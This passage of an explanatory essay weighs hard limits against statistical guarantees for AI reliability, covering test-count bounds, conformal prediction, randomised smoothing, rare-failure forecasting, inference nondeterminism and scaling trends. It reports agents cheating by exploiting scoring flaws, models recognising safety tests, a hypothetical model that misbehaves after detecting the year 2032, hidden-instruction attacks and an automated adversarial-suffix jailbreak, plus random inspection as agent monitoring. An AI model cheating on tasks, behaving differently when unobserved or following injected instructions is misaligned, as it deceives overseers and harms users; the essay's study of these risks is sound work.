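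Bursuc and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification. Even so, between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed tests that the AI had not seen. Weak specifications may not explain all of these failures, but when Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak. If the specification for a limit around a network is too weak, the network may be able to do what the limit was supposed to prevent.

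### What limits cost in usefulness

The main objection to this approach is that limits strict enough to exclude all harm may also exclude everything useful. A lid over the whole Pachinko board would be safe, but it would make the game unplayable. How much useful output a limit blocks depends on whether people can write a rule that separates harmful outputs from useful ones.

A limit need not make a network less accurate if the right answer always obeys it. Suppose the right output in the projection example was (5, 3). The network's output (3, 5) is about 2.8 away from it, while the corrected output (4, 4) is about 1.4 away. Moving to the nearest permitted point never takes an output further from a right answer that obeys the inequality. *HardNet* proves more generally that if ordinary networks can approximate every continuous function, networks with the extra layer can approximate every continuous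 function that obeys the limits. This doesn't show that training will find a good approximation, but *HardNet++* reports no loss of performance in one control problem.

A limit can even make a system more useful. Lean's kernel rejects only faulty proofs, and without it nobody would have had good reason to trust 17 million lines written by a language model.

However, engineers often choose designs that are easier to verify, and these may perform worse. In five cases, the agents that Ye and colleagues tested replaced an algorithm with their own simpler one, which was correct but less efficient. They proved all 250 specifications for the simpler versions but only 201 for the originals. Whether the simpler version is the better choice depends on how much speed matters.

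The objection is most convincing for chatbots that answer any question. The same explanation of how a poison works can help a doctor treat a patient or a criminal kill someone, so no rule about the text alone can allow the first use and prevent the second. Limits on what a model can do are easier to write than limits on what its words may mean. An agent that can read files but not delete them will never delete one as long as its isolation holds, though isolation failed in several tests in 2026. But software permissions don't cover what people do with a chatbot's answers.

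A hospital could avoid the problem by letting its chatbot choose only from 200 leaflets that doctors have approved. Constrained decoding would guarantee that patients see only text from those leaflets, and the doctors could read every possible answer in advance. The chatbot might still pick the wrong leaflet, and it couldn't answer questions that the leaflets don't cover.

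## The case for statistical guarantees

The hospital that restricts its chatbot to 200 approved leaflets can't stop it from picking the wrong one, because nobody can write down which leaflet is right for every question. But the hospital can check a sample of its choices and bound how often they are wrong. People who favour statistical guarantees think most uses of AI are like this. When nobody can specify a task exactly, a bounded failure rate is the most anyone can offer, and it is often enough, just as patients already accept failure rates from medicines and surgeons.

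### Why allowing mistakes helps

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow argued on his blog, Computational Complexity, in April 2026 that machine learning works so well because it doesn't have to work. He adapted this from a remark about the Internet by the networking researcher Jim Kurose. The Internet's lower layers can stay simple because they don't guarantee that any data will arrive. A higher layer called TCP resends lost data, but even TCP may give up and report a failure.

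A neural network has similar freedom because it never has to rule out an answer completely. Fortnow's example is a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose output looks random. A model that can't work out the next number can spread its probability evenly over all the possibilities, which is the best anyone can do without breaking the formula. If it had to commit to one number, it would nearly always be wrong. Fortnow thinks models solve hard problems more often because people let them make mistakes.

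He offers no measurements, but the comparison with the Internet is useful because it suggests when unreliable parts are good enough. TCP can detect that data hasn't arrived and easily send it again. AI systems that write proofs can also detect failures and retry. If a model finds a correct proof in only 1% of independent attempts, then 300 attempts include at least one success with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and a proof checker can pick it out. But an autopilot can't undo a crash by trying again, so somebody has to show that its failure rate is very low from the start.

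### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it will meet, and a tester draws n of these cases independently. All n tests succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

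p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce almost 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion, with the same confidence, takes about three billion tests without a failure, or about 4.7 billion if one test fails.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what this means for software that people's lives depend on. The two NASA researchers note that software doesn't wear out, so a program is either correct or incorrect, and its failures seem random only because its inputs vary. A typical requirement is a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10^10 hours between failures. Engineers running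 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Testing can still take too long when engineers repair each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the flight requirement, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

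Three teams can also write separate versions of a program and let the majority decide, but the versions may fail on the same inputs. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, at least two of the three would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible amount of testing could confirm independence at the level required for flight software. The same problem arises when several AI models check one another's work, especially if they are copies of the same model.

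Testing can work for a system that receives few inputs and is quick to test. If the system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same requirement falls to about 16 months. But most control systems receive several inputs a second. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims about software reliability.

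### Choosing the error rate in advance

Conformal prediction reverses the procedure. Developers first choose an acceptable error rate α, then adjust the system's output to meet it. For a question with several possible answers, the system returns a set of answers that should usually include the right one. With α = 10%, it could work as follows:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers. For each, compute a score that is higher the worse the right answer fits the model's expectations, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave it.
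2. Sort the 99 scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question X, return the set C(X) of all answers whose scores are no higher than the threshold.

If Y is the right answer to the new question, then

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

which is 90% here. To see why, add the score of Y to the other 99. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90%. With N known questions, the threshold is the (N + 1) × (1 − α)th smallest score, rounded up to a whole number.

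The guarantee holds however complicated the model is, and even if the model is bad, though a bad model makes the sets large. The proof assumes only that the N + 1 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) apply the method to long answers. They split each answer into individual claims, give each claim an uncertainty score, and delete those that score above a threshold. They set the threshold so that all the remaining claims are correct with probability at least 1 − α.

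The guarantee is an average over questions, so a filter could meet a 90% target with a success rate of 96% on one half of the questions and 84% on the other. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) used one threshold for questions about inventions and landmarks. The language model Mistral 7B met the target overall, but the filter was too strict for inventions and too lenient for landmarks. The paper's improved method predicts from each question how strict the filter needs to be, which keeps the average guarantee and brings both categories closer to the target. According to the paper, no method can achieve the target exactly for each individual question without strong assumptions.

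The filter can also satisfy the guarantee by deleting every claim, since an empty answer contains no errors. Another language model, GPT-4o, labelled which claims were correct, so the guarantee covers only errors as labelled by GPT-4o, and a false claim that it labelled correct would not count as an error.

### Adding noise on purpose

In randomised smoothing, the operator adds the randomness, whereas in conformal prediction it comes from the questions that people happen to ask. Randomised smoothing is for classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes such as "cat" and "dog". The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to the colour values in each, has the network classify the copies, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

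Let p be the probability that the network answers "cat" for a noisy copy. An attacker then alters the original picture by a distance d, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its colour values. The noisy copies of the two pictures overlap heavily, so the proportion of "cat" answers can't change much. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that it falls at worst to

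Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Cat" keeps its majority if this is more than 1/2, which is true whenever d is smaller than the radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, suppose the colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25, and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "cat". By the 3/n rule, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is about 2.75, so R is about 0.69. In a picture with 3,072 colour values, an attacker could change every value by 3/255 and stay within this radius, because √3072 × 3/255 is about 0.65.

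Given p, the formula for R is certain to hold for every change smaller than R, including the worst one an attacker could find, and for a network of any size. Only p is estimated by sampling, and there is at most a 5% chance that the tester overestimated it. The operator's computer draws the noise, so the draws are independent by design and the attacker can't choose them.

This makes randomised smoothing unusually robust, but it has drawbacks. The network has to recognise pictures through the noise, and each answer takes many runs. Using a million times as many noisy copies would only about double the radius, even if all of them were classified as "cat". The guarantee covers only whether the answer stays the same, so it can hold even when "cat" is wrong. The formula also doesn't apply directly to a chatbot's prompt, because prompts consist of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by a small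 amount such as 3/255.

### Failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests but will still occur among the billions of requests that chatbots handle. For more common failures, developers can at least make tests resemble real use. Pan, Yang and colleagues at OpenAI write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that most safety tests are unrepresentative and that models can generally recognise them as tests. They simulated real use of a new model before its release. The simulation gave useful estimates of how often the model later misbehaved, and the model suspected it was being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. However, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that the simulation is imprecise for sufficiently rare behaviour.

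*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, then sample from this version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This lets them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, where ordinary sampling would most likely find no harmful answers. The method can badly underestimate the risk if the unsafe version rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original does give.

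In a deployment, a few of the many prompts often account for most of the risk. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate for each prompt the probability that a random answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even a prompt that the model almost always refuses usually has a small probability of producing that behaviour. Let Q(n) be the value such that only one prompt in n has a probability of Q(n) or higher. Jones and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in n tends to shrink ln(1/Q(n)) by about the same factor. The table shows an invented example in which each tenfold increase halves it.

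| Number of prompts n | ln(1/Q(n)) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 1 in 7 |

A tester with 1,000 prompts can estimate the first two rows, probably without seeing a single failure, and extrapolate the others.

Jones and colleagues tried this on four Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test and used it to predict how risky the worst prompt would be among up to 90,000. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and they were too low 34% of the time. When they predicted from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten.

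Small risks also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. A developer who waits to find one reliably dangerous prompt would miss this risk.

These forecasts are not statistical guarantees, because nothing bounds their error. The large tests were at most about 1,000 times the size of the small ones, and the prompts for both came from the same source. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* estimated how often 12 models use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the choice of prompts. A rate of rare failures therefore applies to a model together with a set of prompts.

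Extrapolation also needs some early sign of the failure. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives an example much like Arvan's, in which a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, there may be no trend to extrapolate.

### Estimating failure rates from the weights

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that wants to estimate such risks from the weights without running the network. For a simple network like y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), one can calculate the average output without any samples. If x follows a standard bell curve, the average of ReLU(x) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. By symmetry, ReLU(−x) has the same average, so the average of y is about 0.8.

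In a deeper network, the values in later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes these values by their averages, how they vary together, and further numbers that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's numbers from the previous layer's.

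The method works well on wide networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that for networks of a fixed depth it can match the average error of sampling with about 1/n of the computing, where n is the number of units in a layer. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computing that sampling did.

The new method did even better on rare events in another test, where the network's last step was to check whether a number exceeded 3. Taking 5,695 samples is useless for an event much rarer than 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, the new method's typical error was under 30% even for events that occur about once in 570,000 cases, and it still beat the alternatives for events almost 100 times rarer than that.

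However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training creates patterns the method doesn't track, and predicts that trained networks will be much harder. Depth is also a problem, as the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered $100,000 in prizes for better methods. The networks in the final phase were 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, but they also had random weights.

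*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), uses prime factors to show how the assumption behind ARC's estimates differs from the one behind sampling. Suppose we want to know whether more of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even or an odd number of prime factors. We check 1,000 at random and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number. A sampler would assume that the other numbers are similar and estimate a lead of 4 percentage points for "even". ARC would assume that the unchecked numbers split equally unless there is a reason to think otherwise, and would estimate a total lead of 40 numbers.

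For an AI model, this means that good behaviour in tests doesn't count as evidence of good behaviour in untested situations. That is a sensible precaution when the model may recognise tests. But according to the post, such estimates can be terrible if the assumption is wrong, and the theorem about random networks bounds only the average error over many networks. ARC also hasn't worked out how to describe the prompts people write, or how to define harm mathematically.

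### What a measured cheating rate means

Most published failure rates come from running models and counting failures. The AI security startup Gray Swan has compared how often AI agents cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs. The highest rate in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

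Anyone choosing an agent should take the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% seriously, but the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra will cheat in 0.8% of its future tasks. A model that cheats in 20% of runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 0.8%, as does one that cheats in 0.8% of runs of every scenario. A company whose work resembles the one bad scenario would see much more cheating from the first model.

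Testers wouldn't learn much about other kinds of work by running the same 25 scenarios more times. Even if Gray Swan had drawn the scenarios at random from all the kinds of work that agents do, and a model cheated in none of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of work in which the model cheats would be about 11%. Testers need more scenarios to lower that bound.

Low rates also add up over time. Gray Swan says that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day and that developers should aim for a rate very close to zero. An agent that meets 100 independent opportunities a day, and has a 0.8% chance of taking each one, will cheat at least once on 55% of days.

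Finally, testers can only count the cheating they detect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) used a language model to monitor its own tests for cheating, and it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### When conditions change or someone attacks

A statistical guarantee still bounds the failure rate when the mix of cases changes, as long as the change is limited. Critics argue that real cases don't occur with the same frequencies as in testing, because conditions change and attackers choose their inputs. But suppose the failure rate is at most ε in testing, and no case later becomes more than k times as likely. Then the cases that cause failures are also at most k times as likely, so the new failure rate is at most k × ε. If a hospital has bounded its chatbot's error rate at 0.1%, and an epidemic makes some questions up to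 ten times as common, the error rate is still at most 1%.

This argument fails for cases that had no chance of appearing in the tests, such as prompts from the year 2032. If such cases make up a fraction δ of future use, they can raise the failure rate by at most δ. A few strange questions can therefore raise it only slightly, but a condition that suddenly applies to every case can raise it from zero to 100%.

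Smaller changes can also matter. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters for false claims in systems that look up documents before answering. The filters became unreliable when the claims used to set the threshold came from a different source than the claims being filtered. Even when the tasks stay the same, operators can break the guarantee by changing how they run the model. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the weight precision and sampling randomness of eight small models. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and operation substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. Developers can avoid this by recalibrating after every such change.

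Attackers are harder to deal with. Gray Swan also measured how often models followed malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. Within 15 attacks, the rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica. These rates apply only to the attacks Gray Swan tried. Kolter, who is also Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warned that attackers are becoming more sophisticated.

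The objection is therefore correct about guarantees that depend on users to supply random cases. But some guarantees about rates need no such assumption. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced one in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference, which keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in. To limit false claims to about 10% of answers, a program could keep a balance that starts at 0.1. Each answer without a false claim adds 0.001, and each answer with one subtracts 0.009. The lower the balance, the more claims the program deletes. Below zero, it deletes everything, so the next answer can't contain a false claim and the balance rises again. The balance can therefore never fall below −0.009. If E of the first 10,000 answers contain a false claim, then

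0.1 + 0.001 × (10,000 − E) − 0.009 × E ≥ −0.009,

so E is at most 1,010.

This is a hard guarantee about a failure rate, and it holds even if an adversary writes every question. But it requires someone to find out whether each answer was correct before the program gives the next one. An adversary could force the program to delete most of its answers, or make the permitted errors fall on the questions where they do the most damage.

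Operators can also use their own randomness to supervise an agent. If they inspect 5% of its actions, chosen at random after the agent has acted, the probability that they miss all k bad actions is 0.95^k. This holds whatever the agent's strategy, provided the inspectors recognise a bad action when they see one. An agent that misbehaves 60 times has about a 95% chance of being caught, but one that misbehaves once has only a 5% chance, so random inspections offer little protection when a single action could be catastrophic.

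## How unpredictable large neural networks are in practice

Worden and Arvan think large networks are too unpredictable for anyone to prove much about them, while people who favour statistical guarantees count on networks being predictable on average. Both sides could be right, because "unpredictable" has several meanings. A model may answer differently when a user repeats a prompt or changes one word of it, while its average score still follows a smooth curve. Someone who has studied its weights may or may not be able to predict what it will do. A system can be very predictable in one of these senses but not in another. For example, SHA-256 always gives the same digest for the same message, but changing one letter produces a very different digest.

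### The same prompt, different answers

A chatbot's answers vary partly because the program draws tokens at random. But they also vary under greedy decoding, where the program takes the most probable token every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes the random draws from the other cause, rounding. Fixing the seed makes the draws repeatable but has no effect on rounding.

When a computer adds several numbers, the result can depend on the order of the additions, because computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after every addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

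A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why the order in which the numbers are added changes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batches are larger when the server is busier. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would give the same answers. So the system is deterministic, but its complete starting state includes other people's requests, which the user can't see.

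To measure the effect, the company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, using greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the GPU routines so that the order of additions no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

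The fix slows the server. In a speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34% for its own version of the fix, which also makes answers repeatable when the program draws tokens at random.

The answers may still change when the operator switches to another type of GPU, because the new routines depend on the design of the chip (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, 2026). In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), Yuan, Li and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On a mathematics contest, the accuracy of one small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before it answers, varied by about 9 percentage points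 (one standard deviation). This is fewer than three problems, since the contest has only 30, but the length of the answers also varied, by about 9,000 tokens.

Yuan and colleagues found that the runs diverged where two tokens were almost equally probable. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. With 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, accuracy on the contest no longer varied at all, and accuracy on other tests hardly varied.

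In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues instead consider this indeterminism intrinsic to large models, and attribute it partly to the arbitrary order in which parallel processors finish their work. They think complete determinism may be impractical for the most advanced models. Thinking Machines Lab found that this order does not cause the variation when a model generates text, and a software change removed the variation from a very large model. Karelin and colleagues are right that repeatability makes a model slower, and many operators may not want to pay for the lost speed, but an operator who needs repeatable answers can have them.

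### How small differences grow

A repeatable model can still be very sensitive to small changes in its input. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) altered the numbers that represent the prompt in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, by far less than changing a word would, and compared the altered runs with one another.

In about 90% of the pairs, both runs wrote the same text for a while, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank. Then the model reached a near tie between two tokens, the runs chose different ones, and their texts quickly diverged. On the pinball table, by contrast, the gap between two balls grows at least fivefold at every collision.

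Researchers usually measure chaos with the Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate λ in Ganguly's formula for how long a forecast stays useful. Jaca and colleagues write that the jumps prevent a robust estimate of it, though they still interpret their results as signs of chaos. They suggest counting the tokens before the first split instead. Longer answers are more likely to split. If rounding has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of changing each token, two runs of 1,000 tokens have about a 63% chance of splitting (1 − 0.999^1000). For 10,000 tokens, the chance is over 99.99%.

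A difference between two runs can also disappear. When Jaca and colleagues limited how many earlier tokens the model could use, the altered prompt sometimes fell outside that limit before any generated token had changed, and the two runs then never diverged.

Other researchers use the word "chaotic" for something that happens within a single pass through the network. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input of two models in extremely small steps. Most steps changed nothing because rounding removed the difference, but a few caused sudden jumps. They report average sensitivities in the millions. These figures are so large because they divide the size of a jump by the size of a far smaller step; the largest total drift they list for a model's final internal state is about 0.015. When they averaged 100 runs with a little added noise, one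 sensitivity estimate fell from over 900 to about 600, close to the value the network's formula gives without rounding.

The jumps do matter when an input makes two tokens almost equally probable. Islam and colleagues constructed such an input and moved it by at most 10^-8 in each of two directions. The most probable token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points.

In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Timothy Jones (2026) found chaos in the strict sense, but in a different kind of loop. The program usually feeds one chosen token back into the model, but some newer methods feed back a blend, which is the average of the lists of numbers that represent all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike a single token, a blend can change by any tiny amount. Jones kept the prompt fixed and fed each blend back as the next input. At some settings the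 loop settled into repeating text, such as "is it is it", and at others tiny differences grew exponentially. Changing only the temperature setting, which makes the probabilities more or less even, produced chaos in 11 of 14 models.

In one set of chaotic loops, the median λ was 0.30 per step, so a gap grows by a factor of e^0.3, or about 1.35, each time. A rounding error of 10^-16 then needs about

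ln(10^16)/0.3 ≈ 123 steps

to reach a size of 1. On Heninger's pinball table, a gap grows by the same factor in at most 23 collisions.

Jones also changed only how the computer grouped its calculations into batches. This altered the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. With ordinary greedy decoding, changing the batch size altered 2.3% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems. For three reasoning models that sampled their tokens at random, it altered between 10% and 22% of answers. All of those changes occurred on problems where the model reached its token limit in at least one run, and none occurred on the 477 problems that the models finished both times. Jones cautions that this doesn't establish the rate for completed reasoning in general, but it suggests that a change in wording often leaves the conclusion unchanged.

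Some blended loops are therefore chaotic. For ordinary text generation, it is more accurate to call the model sensitive near ties, because nobody has shown that small differences grow at a steady rate there.

Hard guarantees hold even for the chaotic loops. Every blend is a weighted average of the tokens' lists of numbers, so after one step the loop always stays within the region those lists enclose, just as the density of fish in the pond always stays between 0 and 1. Jones also used interval arithmetic, the basis of interval propagation, to prove that a certain eight-step loop exists in a complete language model with half a billion weights, and that it attracts every state close enough to it. The proof covers all the model's layers, but only one prompt and one choice of settings.

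Other guarantees about these loops are too weak to be useful. Jones proved that above a certain temperature the loop must settle down, wherever it starts. But for the model he studied most closely, that temperature is more than 1,000 times the highest at which he found chaos without other interventions. The proof has to assume the worst case at every step, which real loops never come close to.

### Changed words and deliberate attacks

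Users change whole words, which makes much more difference than a rounding error. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even minor changes made without malicious intent can make a model significantly less reliable. Islam and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which asking a model to play a role turned 13.78% of its correct answers into wrong ones. A tester who tries only one wording would not notice these effects.

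Changes chosen by an attacker can do far more damage than random changes of the same size. Many small changes with random signs largely cancel out, as noise in a network's weights does, but an attacker can choose changes that all shift the output in the same direction. A network can therefore be stable under random disturbances and still fail under an attack.

Language models fail in this way. Islam and colleagues also cite attacks that Andy Zou, Zico Kolter and others published in 2023, which overcame models' safeguards more than 80% of the time. The attackers ran an automated search for a string of characters that makes a model comply when added after a forbidden request. Developers have since improved their defences, but every model in Gray Swan's tests followed at least one malicious instruction hidden in other material.

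Repeatability makes it easier to search for attacks, because an attack that works once on a perfectly repeatable model will work every time. Removing the variation caused by server load doesn't protect an operator against attackers, and may help them.

### Whether mistakes follow a pattern

A model's mistakes are easier to foresee if it makes the same ones every time. In research at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

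error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has an average squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

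Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on questions about science, programming and safety, usually at least 30 times per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the less coherent their errors became. Harder questions need more reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared different runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less coherent.

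The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. All the models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

Hägele and colleagues expect that future AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. That would make individual failures harder to predict. But scattered errors are easier to reduce, because an operator can run the model several times and combine the answers. In the experiments, combining answers made errors more coherent. It doesn't help when an action can't be undone.

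The program drew tokens at random, and in some tests it also varied the examples in the prompt. Part of the scatter in the results therefore came from randomness that an operator could switch off, so the experiments did not measure chaos. With greedy decoding and a fixed prompt, the model would make the same mistake every time, but nobody would necessarily know in advance what that mistake would be.

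### Smooth trends in averages

Large networks are at their most predictable when researchers average over many cases. To train a language model, developers reduce its loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. As Hägele and colleagues note, the loss generally follows a scaling law: it falls as a power of the number of weights N,

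loss(N) ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, a model with ten times as many weights would have 10^(−0.1) = 79% of the loss, and multiplying the number of weights by ten again would reduce the loss by the same factor. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computing power. Developers can therefore train a few small models, draw the curve, and estimate the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

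These averages are smooth even though training is extremely sensitive to small changes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10^-10 could have the same effect as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. The paper also argues that it is practically impossible to predict when a growing network will gain a particular ability. Someone who knows the loss is like an expert Pachinko player who knows a machine's odds but can't predict where the next ball will land.

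Time horizons are closer to what users care about. The evaluation organisation METR gives models tasks, most of them in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. Researchers then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on that time, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the estimated chance of success is one half. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

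This trend predicts next year's average performance reasonably well, but a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon. Horizons for higher success rates are much shorter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025 but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

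We can use these two figures to see what stricter demands would mean. Let H be the 50% horizon, t the length of a task, and p the chance of success. A standard S-shaped curve has the form

p/(1 − p) = (H/t)^k.

With H = 289 minutes, the curve passes through 80% at 27 minutes if k is about 0.585. The same curve reaches 99% only for tasks of about seven seconds. That is too far from the data to be a reliable estimate, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks may have to be for a system that usually works to almost never fail.

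A 50% chance of success could mean that each task is like a coin toss, or that the model always solves one half of the tasks and never the other. In the second case, someone who knew the tasks well could predict every result. Data from real work suggest that the type of task matters a lot. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. The paper also estimates that the agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

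Trends can also change. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI capability started to improve faster around 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have underestimated this progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts extending METR's trend are now too high. He points out that the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with 80% reliability in the company's own work grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied.

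The tests also have to change as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR (2026) needed longer ones. A trend fitted to changing tests is useful for planning, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on how badly a model will behave in the future.

### Predicting behaviour from an explanation

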